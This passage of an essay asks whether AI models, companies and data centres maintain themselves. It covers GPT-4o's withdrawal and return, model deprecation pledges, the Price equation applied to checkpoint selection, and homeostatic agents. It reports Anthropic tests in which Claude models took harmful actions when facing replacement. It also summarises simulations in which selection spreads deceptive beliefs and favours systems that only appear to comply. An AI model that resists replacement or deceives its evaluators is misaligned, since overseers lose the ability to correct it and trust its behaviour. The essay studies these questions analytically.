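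The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He added, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer its older models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that the model was back by 13 August. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.5, another older model, remained exclusive to the more expensive Pro plan because it used so much processing power.

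On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. OpenAI said it had brought the model back after first withdrawing it because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It said it had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

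That percentage probably understates the demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and after August only paying customers could select it. It may also represent many people: if OpenAI was counting against something like the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people a day.

Even then, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other programs send requests to a model. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove two 2024 versions of GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

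### Other reasons to keep or drop a model

Factors other than popularity also affect whether a model is released or kept in use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI explains that safety tests before launch can also block a release, in which case the public never gets to judge the model.

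In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to preserve models' weights even after it stops offering the models. The pledge covers every model it releases and those it uses heavily inside the company, and it lasts for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap compared with serving a model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes the pledge and Anthropic's reason for retiring models, which is that the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

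Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives safety as one reason for the commitments. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also decided to interview models before retiring them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral sentiments about its retirement, and its requests included more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for such users. So the model's output influenced company policy, though it didn't keep the model in service.

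Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic nevertheless kept it available, and The Decoder reports that its popularity made it a natural first exception. Anthropic has made no similar commitment for later models.

### What developers score at each stage

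Developers and users make choices at several stages, and they measure different things at each. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training.

| Stage | What developers score | Does an accurate world model raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps in pre-training | The probability given to each next token | Usually, for whatever the text describes |
| Gradient steps in reinforcement learning | Reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval | Yes where a signal checks the facts; otherwise it may help more to predict the rater |
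| Choice among checkpoints | Results in mathematics, coding, chat and personality tests | Yes in mathematics and coding, less clearly in the others |
| Release tests | Safety results, experts' impressions and users' reactions | Sometimes, but dangerous knowledge can count against release |
| Usage and revenue | How many people choose the model, what they pay and what it costs to run | Yes if customers can tell good answers from bad ones and care about the difference |
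| Retirement | Remaining use, running costs and the quality of the replacement | Only relative to newer models |
| Reuse in successors | Whether the old model's data, feedback or weights improve the next one | Yes if accuracy is what the developers want to pass on |

A gradient step changes one network instead of choosing between several, so it isn't selection in the biologist's sense. For a model, being reused comes closest to having offspring. What users liked about GPT-4o influenced how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 contains no exact copy of GPT-4o.

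The stages can also work against one another. Retirement may remove a model that has extensive knowledge just because a newer one has more. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT because few people used them and it wanted to serve its newer models better.

Users' preferences don't always favour accuracy. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time in its two quicker settings because users preferred faster responses. It recommended longer reasoning for work where accuracy matters more. But users sometimes want better answers. OpenAI said its update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 made answers more accurate and directly reflected user feedback.

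### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes it possible to calculate how selection changes a trait. Suppose each member of a population has a trait *z* and leaves *w* copies or successors. If a bar marks an average, then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The left side of the equation is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average number of successors. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term is the population average of a quantity that covers any change in the trait between a parent and its successors, such as one due to retraining.

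Suppose a developer has four checkpoints and will keep two. The approval scores are the share of test users who liked each one.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Approval | Kept for accuracy? | Kept for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | No | No |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The average accuracy at the start is 0.75. If a kept checkpoint counts as one successor and a discarded one as none, the average number of successors is 0.5 either way.

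If the developer keeps the two most accurate checkpoints, the covariance between being kept and accuracy is

(0.8 + 0.9)/4 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.05.

Exact copies have the same accuracy as their parents, so the last term is zero. Dividing 0.05 by 0.5 gives a rise of 0.10 in average accuracy, from 0.75 to 0.85.

If the developer keeps the two most popular checkpoints, which are A and D, the covariance with accuracy is

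(0.6 + 0.9)/4 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.

Average accuracy stays at 0.75, while average approval rises from 0.70 to 0.85. The developer has selected as strictly as before, discarding two of the four checkpoints, but the selection did not favor accuracy.

The last term matters once developers retrain what they have kept. If fine-tuning A and D on users' ratings lowers the accuracy of each by 0.05, the term equals −0.025. Dividing by 0.5 gives a fall of 0.05, so the average accuracy drops to 0.70 from the 0.75 that remained after the choice of A and D.

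The Price equation is a mathematical identity that holds for any population, so it can't predict what developers will decide to keep. It does show that selection improves a model's knowledge of rivers or medicine only to the extent that this knowledge correlates with what the selectors measure. When they measure their own approval, knowledge about the selectors is the most likely to spread. That would still be a world model in the broad sense, since raters and customers are part of a model's surroundings.

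### Simulated and mathematical selection

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, ran simulations in which developers select models by test score. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". A belief has a signal, which is what it contributes to the test score, and a true value, which is how good its effects on the world would be. The signal and the value have a correlation ρ. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

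1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

or 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Models with higher scores then leave more copies.

In the simplest version, ρ had little effect on the models' final scores, but raising it from 0 to 1 increased their average true value from about −0.03 to 0.40 and reduced the final share of deceptive beliefs from about 35% to zero. The Price equation predicts this, because selection acts on the score and changes the true value only to the extent that the two are correlated. Stricter selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on its final state.

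In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Only 10% of the beliefs started in the deceptive cluster, but about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since some beliefs from the neutral cluster also meet the definition of deceptive. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined mutation, tests that adapted to the models, and evaluators that got better at spotting true value. The simulation leaves out everything that happens after release. A harmful belief never causes a complaint or a rollback, so nothing corrects it the way GPT-4o's April update was corrected within four days.

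Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards the same choice for every copy. Copies that made that choice multiply, and the rest leave no successors. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, a lineage whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choosing the task and 20% choosing conduct, even though a copy following this mixture is rewarded only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

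One could therefore count the copies in a successful lineage and work out how often the environment rewards each action. In the broad sense, the lineage has a world model, a single number that models the selectors' behaviour. No copy has to repair itself or obtain energy. However, the result depends on strict assumptions. Brennan and colleagues note that the best mixture can change if copies face different conditions or if the wrong action is not fatal. Real developers seldom discard every instance of a model that chose wrongly once.

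Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate what a lineage loses by having the wrong mixture. If the environment rewards the first action with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of copies take it, the growth lost per generation is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

With *p* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, this comes to about 0.19, so the lineage's growth factor per generation is roughly 18% smaller than the best lineage's. Lo and Zhao then let agents generate variants of themselves and keep whichever scores best with an evaluator. If the evaluator has the wrong target, say 0.5 instead of 0.8, the agents converge on 0.5. They converge faster when they generate more variants, and their measured performance improves as they do. Selection by real outcomes can correct the population, but this may take a long time.

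OpenAI's April update broadly resembles this. User ratings helped move the model away from what OpenAI wanted, while results on the tests it relied on looked good.

### People who restore what has helped them

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when natural selection would favour machines that do so. Their model is relevant here because it includes people's upkeep of machines in the mathematics of selection.

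In the model, an AI instance either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to replicate. Helping slows its replication. But instances of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all, and their recovery then depends largely on people. If people prefer to restore instances that have helped them, helping makes recovery more likely.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a selfish lineage doubles in each normal period and a helpful one grows by half. In every fourth period, a failure occurs and people restore 10% of the selfish instances and 80% of the helpful ones. Over four periods, the selfish lineage shrinks to 2³ × 0.1 = 0.8 times its original size, while the helpful one grows to 1.5³ × 0.8 = 2.7 times. If people can't tell the two apart and restore 45% of each, the selfish lineage grows to 3.6 times its original size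 and the helpful one to about 1.5 times.

Lo and Zhao prove that two thresholds exist when restoration is the only thing people provide. If people target restoration too inaccurately, selection favours not helping at all, even among AI systems that cannot restore themselves. If AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, relative to what people can do, selection favours not helping even when people target perfectly. Strong penalties for selfishness don't solve the problem when people judge imperfectly, because such penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

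So a lineage that depends on people to restore it can face a pressure to suit them. A lineage that can restore itself no longer faces that pressure, which reverses the usual self-maintenance argument. The model is about helpfulness, though, and has no variable for what an AI system knows. Knowledge would matter in it only where a system needs it to help people or to seem to help them.

### When outputs become training data

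Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that language models are already close to organisms that act on their surroundings and sense the results. They start from active inference, a theory related to Friston's free energy principle, which holds that an organism reduces its prediction errors both by improving its model and by changing the world. In reply to the claim by Pezzulo and colleagues that generative AI is passive, they argue that a language model's outputs are actions because people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software and change their minds after reading them. Some of the results end up in text that developers use to train later models.

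In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues thought that this loop was still open, or at least very slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what a model had done came back to it. They expected developers to close the loop in three ways, from loosest to tightest:

- A model's outputs appear on the internet, and developers train the next model on them.
- Developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
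- Training continues during use, so that each user's response updates the model directly.

GPT-4o is an example of something like the second route. Users rated its answers by pressing a button, and OpenAI trained the April update partly on those ratings. The feedback was still slow compared with that of a bacterium, which senses the effect of a run within seconds.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that closing the loop would make models learn to change the world so that it matches their predictions. This doesn't follow from pre-training alone. When a network trains on a page of text, the page already exists, and the update depends only on the probability the network assigned to it. If an earlier model's clichés have made the web easier to predict, the next model will get a lower penalty, but its training doesn't reward the earlier model for spreading them. Models are under pressure to influence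 future data only if their training or selection depends on the effects of their outputs. Reinforcement learning on users' reactions creates this dependence within a conversation, and developers may create it over years by keeping whichever line of models does best.

The argument is stronger when it concerns knowledge. If a model's training data include the consequences of its own outputs, it can learn what those consequences tend to be, which it may not be able to learn from text written by people. That would answer part of Pezzulo and colleagues' objection.

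### Does selection take the place of self-maintenance?

The self-maintenance argument arguably applies to GPT-4o. Its place in ChatGPT depended on how it behaved, much as a farm animal's place in a herd depends on what its keeper wants. Its users' attachment brought it back in August 2025, and their move to newer models gave OpenAI a reason to retire it. As a running service, GPT-4o would also fail the scrambling test, because OpenAI would soon have taken it down if someone had shuffled its weights. An organism's behaviour likewise affects whether it gets what it needs, and natural selection acts on that behaviour whether the food comes from a pond or a keeper.

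But GPT-4o did none of this maintenance itself. Its warm style led people to ask for its return, and OpenAI then decided to supply the processors and electricity. If OpenAI had ignored them, nothing the model could do in a conversation would have kept it running. The models that took harmful actions in Anthropic's tests are a partial exception, because a model that really prevented its own replacement would be doing a little of its own maintenance, and would need accurate information about the people and machines involved. But those were tests, and Anthropic responded by promising to keep the weights of its released models whether or not they behave this way.

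Leaving service also isn't much like death, because a withdrawn model can return if its files survive. OpenAI could bring back the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, and the whole model in August, only because it still had the files after ChatGPT stopped using them. A lineage of bacteria that has starved can't return when conditions improve. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's pledge to preserve weights a good precedent but doubts that it benefits models directly. That doubt doesn't affect the comparison here, since the file persists whether or not the model benefits.

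The effect of accuracy on GPT-4o's survival was also indirect because it depended on how users responded, whereas a bacterium that makes a mistake about sugar can go hungry as a direct result. The subscribers who won GPT-4o's return praised its warmth and its help with creative ideas. Accuracy may have mattered more in its final retirement, if people moved to GPT-5.2 because it gave better answers, but OpenAI's usage figure doesn't show whether they moved for that reason or because the default model changed.

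## An AI company with its data centres: which system maintains itself

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the service ended, but the model's files, the servers and the company remained. Whether "the AI" maintains itself therefore depends on which of these the term means.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start with the language model and ask whether it is an agent. They set three conditions:

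- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system would break down without certain things, so those things are good for it and others are bad, whatever anyone else thinks.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its own behaviour, which it adjusts according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. When a nurse looks after a hospital patient, the patient benefits, but the care isn't the patient's action because the nurse is its source.

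Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails on individuality because people and machines outside it keep it in existence. They argue that it also fails on normativity, because it doesn't decay when it performs badly and its standard of success comes from a training objective that engineers chose. Their evidence is that a model can often find a mistake in its previous answer when a user asks, but doesn't notice it otherwise. This evidence is out of date, since models trained to reason at length often correct themselves halfway through an answer. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because those models learned to correct themselves through a training objective too.

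Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models only partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model needs a prompt to start, but each word it generates becomes part of its next input, and developers can add memory, planning and tools that give it more influence over that input. An agent that works for hours on one instruction generates much of its own input, but it obtains none of its own electricity.

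These failures are not evidence that the system lacks a world model. Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", and a library can be full of accurate information without being an agent.

They also find it hard to say what "the system" in GPT is. It might be the numbers that represent the prompt, the fixed operations that transform them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. There are also several larger candidates at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

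| Candidate | Energy and parts it obtains | What it repairs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | None | Nothing | Loss or deletion of every copy |
| Running instance | None; it uses what the server provides | Mistakes in its own work, but no hardware | A power cut or a command to stop |
| Server | Current from the socket, but no spare parts | Flipped bits in its memory | A fault that nobody fixes |
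| Data centre | Power from the grid or from generators on site; parts that its owner orders | Failed servers and disks, through its staff | A very long power cut, neglect or closure by its owner |
| Company | Electricity, processors and labour, which it buys | Equipment, software and gaps in its staff | Bankruptcy, a decision to close or sometimes a takeover |
| Wider economy | Fuel, ores and food | Most of its own machines and institutions | Only a very general collapse |

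Barandiaran and Almendros would include even more. They regard the people who wrote a language model's training text, the badly paid workers who label data, and the mines and power stations the model depends on as part of what makes it what it is. But a system that large includes nearly everybody, so we can infer very little about one language model inside it from the fact that the whole system keeps itself going.

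The data centre is a more interesting candidate because it may have batteries and generators that keep it working through a short power cut. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) discusses a similar place, the control centre near Reading that keeps Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on the power it regulates. If it let demand outstrip supply, its backup generators would keep it going through the blackout only for a limited time. It also uses AI systems to forecast demand and the weather, so it has information about its own power supply and could stop working if that information were badly wrong.

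Nave nevertheless denies that the control centre is like an organism. Its wires and transistors stay intact without power, and it can resume work when the power returns, whereas a cell's enzymes and membrane fall apart without the activity they make possible. A data centre differs from a cell in the same way. The control centre's forecasts are not a sign of self-maintenance either, since engineers added them to keep other people's houses supplied with electricity.

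### Closure of constraints

To make this difference exact, Nave turns to a theory from biology. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define a constraint as something that affects a process without changing in the course of it. Blood vessels direct oxygen to the body's cells, for example, and have the same shape after the oxygen has passed. More formally, C is a constraint on the process A → B at a timescale τ if

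1. the process goes differently under C's influence, and
2. the aspects of C that make this difference stay the same at that timescale.

The timescale matters because constraints wear out. An enzyme is unchanged after a reaction but eventually breaks down, and the cell has to make another. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, are constraints on the making of the enzyme, so the enzyme depends on them.

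A set of constraints has closure if

- each of them depends directly on at least one other in the set,
- each of them helps to produce or maintain at least one other in the set, and
- the set can't be split into two closed sets.

"Directly" means that one constraint controls the last step in producing or repairing the other. A system with closure still takes in energy and matter, and it may rely on outside constraints that it does nothing to maintain.

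On this definition, a language model's weights are a constraint because they strongly affect how a server turns a question into an answer, and answering doesn't change them. The server is also a constraint, since it channels electric current and lasts for years. When one of its disks fails, a technician replaces it, so the server depends directly on the technician.

For closure, the technician would also have to depend directly on something in the company. The company pays her from customers' fees, but she has to buy, eat and digest food before her own cells can use it to repair her body. Montévil and Mossio discuss a similar case, a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. They deny that the group has closure in the strict sense, because other steps come between the hunt and its effect on anyone's body, which presumably makes the dependence on hunters indirect. They admit that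 the example needs a finer analysis. If they are right, an AI company probably lacks closure too, although each of its technicians has it.

Montévil and Mossio's method for drawing boundaries supports the same conclusion. To find the boundary between two organisms that depend on each other, one can expand an imaginary volume through space and count the dependencies between constraints inside it. The count rises quickly within an organism and levels off at its edge. In a data centre, the count would probably rise fastest when the volume reached a technician. Rows of servers would add little, because servers don't build or repair one another.

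An AI company has a circular flow of money, in which fees pay for electricity, electricity produces answers and answers bring in fees, but circularity is not enough for closure. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, compare organisms with the water cycle, in which rivers, seas, clouds and rain turn into one another. The slope of the ground directs the river, but the water cycle doesn't produce that slope. Much of what directs an AI company's money, such as banks, contract law and the electricity grid, would also exist without the company. The comparison is a little unfair, since the company does build some of what directs its money, including data centres and billing software.

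Mossio and Bich know of no clear case of closure without living parts, apart from theoretical and computer models. They do not object in principle to closure in larger systems that contain organisms, such as ecosystems. A company might therefore qualify if one relaxed the requirement of direct dependence, but only because people work there. A data centre that ran language models without any people would be a much weaker candidate.

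### Scrambling the weights

The scrambling test, which breaks the match between a system's internal state and its surroundings, gives different results for different candidates. For example, someone might shuffle the weights of a company's main model and all its backups.

| System | An hour later | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | As safe as before | Probably gone, because nobody wants it |
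| Running instance | Producing nonsense | No longer running |
| Servers and data centre | Unharmed | Probably running another model, perhaps for another owner |
| Company | Facing angry customers | Possibly bankrupt |
| Wider economy | Almost unaffected | Almost unaffected, since customers have switched to rival models |

The information in the weights matters far more to the company than to the building or the economy, so its importance doesn't simply grow with the size of the system.

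The result of shuffling the weights also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the backups survive and count as part of the company, engineers can restore the model within hours. If "the model" means these particular weights in this order, shuffling destroys it instantly, but only because of how it was defined.

The choice of timescale makes just as much difference. Suppose that a company has a 95% chance of surviving each year with its weights intact and a 70% chance with them scrambled. (These figures are invented, and I use the chance of survival here as a simpler measure of viability than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's.)

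| Time after scrambling | Survival with weights intact | Survival with weights scrambled | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.99% | 99.90% | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 95% | 70% | 25 |
| 5 years | 77.4% | 16.8% | 60.6 |
| 50 years | 7.7% | almost 0% | 7.7 |

Scrambling the model makes almost no difference to whether the company is still running a day later. The difference is largest after about six years and then shrinks, because at later dates the company would probably have failed even with its model intact. Someone who tested only after a day or after a century would conclude that the company had no use for its model.

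A cleaner test than shuffling would be to give the company an equally capable model that had learned about a different world, such as one where every medicine has a different safe dose. The model's answers would be fluent and often wrong. Doctors might soon cancel their subscriptions, but people who use the model to write birthday poems might never notice. The company has a stake in its model's accuracy only where mistakes would lose it money, customers or permission to operate.

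### Do companies maintain themselves?

The British management theorist Stafford Beer thought that companies and organisms survive in similar ways. His viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), uses the nervous system as a guide to what an organisation needs in a changing environment. It has five functions:

1. operations, which do the organisation's main work,
2. coordination between those operations,
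3. day-to-day control of them, including the division of resources,
4. looking outwards and ahead, to see how the organisation needs to adapt, and
5. policy, which balances present demands against future ones.

Each operation is itself a viable system with the same five functions. In an AI company, one operation might be a data centre whose managers watch the local price of electricity.

Beer's model describes regulation and doesn't require a company to produce its own parts. It builds on the work of Ashby, whose theorem with Conant also covers regulators that don't maintain themselves. Some writers interpret autopoiesis through Ashby's ideas, which would make the gap between regulation and self-production small. Bich and Arnellos disagree, arguing that autopoiesis and Ashby's framework rest on different and often incompatible assumptions.

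The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied the idea of autopoiesis to society. In his theory, social systems consist of communications that produce more communications, and organisations consist of decisions that lead to more decisions. For instance, when a board decides to build a data centre, managers have to decide on a site and a supplier. The theory treats people as part of the organisation's environment. *Autopoiesis, self-organization and operative closure in organizations in poststructuralist perspective* lists this and the account of closure among the theory's most controversial features.

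An organisation could be closed in Luhmann's sense without physically maintaining itself. If both the technicians and the power grid are outside the organisation, outsiders do all its repairs and supply all its energy, so it could be as dependent on others as a weight file is.

A more basic objection comes from Maturana and Varela's definition, which requires a system to produce its own components. Varela kept the word "autopoiesis" for systems whose parts produce one another materially, as molecules do in a cell, and used a broader term, operational closure, for other self-contained networks. A company hires its staff and buys its chips from manufacturers, rather than producing either. Its parts also outlast it, since if the company fails, its servers are sold and its staff look for other jobs. Montévil and Mossio similarly note that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone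 takes it apart.

Some parts of a company do disappear with it. The post of head of security ends when the company does, even if the person who held it is fine, and so do the company's budgets, passwords and internal rules. Keeping these in order takes constant work, which the company pays for out of its own income. This seems to me the best case for calling a company self-maintaining, though it maintains its organisation and buys most of its physical parts from others.

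### Which part knows the market?

A company that has to make money to survive needs accurate information about customers, rivals and prices, but its language model doesn't necessarily have this information. Similarly, a human body has to keep track of food and danger, and it feeds both its brain and its mitochondria, the structures that supply its cells with energy. The brain models the body's surroundings, while a mitochondrion responds to conditions inside its cell. Nobody could tell from a mitochondrion's state whether a car is coming, even though both it and the brain may die if the car hits the body.

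A part therefore doesn't have the body's model just because it shares the body's fate. The brain has that model because it receives signals from the eyes and ears and controls the muscles. The regulator theorems don't show which part has the model either, because they apply to the regulator as a whole.

A company's information about its market may be in its accounts, its sales database or its employees' memories. Some of it may be outside the company, if customers know what they would pay and the company finds out only by changing its prices. In Beer's terms, a chatbot that answers questions about tomato plants belongs to operations, while most market research belongs to the function that monitors the company's environment. The chatbot can answer those questions well without any information about how many people subscribe.

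Executives could change this by giving an AI agent the sales figures and letting it decide how many processors to order. The agent would then need a model of the market, and its position would be more like the brain's. It would need the model to do the job, and so would a consultant doing the same job for a fee.

The world model that a company sells differs from the one it needs to maintain itself. An atlas publisher may go bankrupt if its maps are wrong, so it employs people to correct them, but the atlases don't contain the information it needs to decide how many copies to print. Most commercial language models are similar. The company's need for income pushes its developers to train and select models that are accurate about whatever customers ask about and can check.

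### Models that help to build their successors

Language models now help produce language models by writing code and supplying training data. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the company DeepSeek had a large model generate about 800,000 examples and then trained smaller models on them. In another method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles people wrote, and developers then train it on the revised answers.

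An AI system can do part of the work of developing the next model without having any control over it. Developers still choose the next model's goals, pay for its training and decide whether to release it.

Closure of constraints offers a way to specify what would have to change for a model to count as maintaining itself. A model's weights depend directly on the training code, which controls how training sets them. If Claude wrote that code, the code would depend in turn on an earlier set of weights. Similarly, a cell keeps replacing its enzymes, so the population of enzymes lasts although no single enzyme does. But if engineers correct Claude's code afterwards, their work is the last step, so the code depends on Claude only indirectly.

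If nobody checked the code, the weights and the code could depend directly on each other. They might then meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure, with the power stations and chip factories as outside constraints, but the closure would be very thin. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that the definition fits many simple systems that nobody would call alive, and a pair of files that help to produce each other looks like a good example. Neither file would decay if the process stopped, so someone could restart it ten years later if the disks were still intact.

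Rubin and colleagues would probably reject the comparison with a cell for another reason. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of life, but argue that no algorithm fully captures how organisms produce the conditions of their own existence. If they are right, a program that writes programs does not become closed by going through more generations.

Working on its successors may still lead a model to learn about the machines it runs on. To write good training code, Claude needs information about processors, memory and how they fail. This is closer to what a self-maintaining system would need to know than facts about the rivers of France are. But the task explains this need without reference to survival, since Claude would need the same information to write training code for a rival company.

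Revenue forms a wider loop, in which customers pay for the computing that serves them. But a company that loses money can keep buying processors for years if investors expect profits later. During that time, its survival may depend more on investors' expectations than on how accurate its models are.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could come to form a single evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, show that such mergers can happen. They normally pass from mother to child, which ties their success to their host's. Nothing comparable yet ties a language model to its users. They don't pass it on with their genes, and a company can copy or delete it whether or not they have children. Even after a merger, the AI part would not necessarily model the larger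 individual's surroundings. Mitochondria have been part of larger individuals for over a billion years without acquiring such a model.

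## Networks, robots and simulated agents given needs of their own

An AI company may need income to survive, but its language model doesn't. Some researchers have tried to build needs directly into artificial systems, so that a system's own mistakes harm its ability to learn or drain its energy. If such needs push a system to model its surroundings, these experiments are the best place to observe this effect.

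### A network that adjusts its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a small network that classifies images, such as handwritten digits. They made its ability to learn depend on its inputs by having those inputs affect its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up when things change, and if it is too high, each new example overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones.

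In this design, the digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network either "ingests" or rejects the digit in front of it:

1. It classifies the image.
2. If its answer is 5 or more, it proposes raising the rate by a fixed step. Otherwise it proposes lowering it by the same step.
3. It simulates training itself on recent labelled images, once at the proposed rate and once at the current one.
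4. It adopts the proposed rate if that version classifies the images more accurately.

Man and colleagues compared this "homeostatic" network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random. To change the meaning of the inputs, they swapped the labels of two digits, so that every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and vice versa. This swap also reversed the two digits' effects on the learning rate.

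With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training data. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant network fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When calm and stormy periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its rate quickly in stormy periods but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have made it somewhat less accurate in calm ones.

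Man and colleagues think the network did well because it had "skin in the game", meaning that if it misreads a digit, it mispredicts what the digit will do to it. But in their published pseudocode, the network's answer, not the true digit, determines both the rate it tests and the rate it adopts. If it misreads a 3 as an 8, it tests a higher rate and keeps that rate if it helps, so the mistake does no damage. The useful information comes from step 3, which measures accuracy against labels that people supplied.

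A better control would keep step 3 but toss a coin to decide whether to propose a higher or lower rate. The randomly wandering network differs from this control because its rate didn't respond to how often the labels changed. If the coin-tossing network did as well as the original, the digits' effects on the original network would explain none of its success. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test their method against Adam, a standard way of adjusting the size of training steps.

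At worst, a network's learning rate would fall to zero. The network would then stop learning, but its weights would remain unchanged.

### Rewards for staying within limits

Man and colleagues object that earlier "homeostatic" systems merely followed instructions to keep some arbitrary number within a range. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, tries to make the number less arbitrary by tying reward to the state of a body. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give the reward as

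r = β(D_t − D_{t+1}),

where the drive D measures how far the body is from its ideal state and β is a constant. The agent earns a reward whenever it moves closer to the ideal.

In one of their simulations, the ideal energy level is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy and a meal adds 0.1. The same meal is then worth very different amounts:

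| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.403 | 8.8 |
| −0.1 | −0.003 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.297 | −4.8 |

An agent with this reward does better if it tracks its own energy as well as the food. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this approach, similarly notes that organisms have to estimate their internal states accurately enough to regulate them.

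In the simplest of Yoshida and Man's experiments, the pressure to use information came from the reward. One agent, the Possessor, can either eat food or pass it to a Partner, which has no other source. A run ends if either agent stays low on energy for ten steps in a row, so the Possessor must feed the Partner to keep the run going. Yet the Possessor rarely passed any food when the reward covered only its own energy, even when it could observe the Partner's energy.

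The agent began to share food when the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to its own. If it could also observe the Partner's energy, it learned to pass food when the Partner needed it most. Without that information, it passed more than necessary. Information about the Partner was useful only when the reward depended on the Partner. The reward formula had no term for the end of a run.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes similar variables for AI agents, such as energy, heat and motor strain, and claims that their influence can't be reduced to externally defined objectives. This seems wrong for these agents, because their designers choose the variables, the acceptable ranges and the penalty for leaving those ranges. Designers may decide that no success at a task can make up for overheating. That would change the agent's behaviour, but it is still a decision about how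 to score the agent.

Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, predict that agents trained to maintain themselves will develop world models if their networks have a memory. They report no experiments of their own and rely mainly on work by Wang and colleagues, whose agents had such a memory and came to behave as if they were planning with a model. But Wang's agents learned from ordinary rewards, so their behaviour is evidence for the effect of memory and varied tasks rather than mortality.

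### A robot that orders its own spare parts

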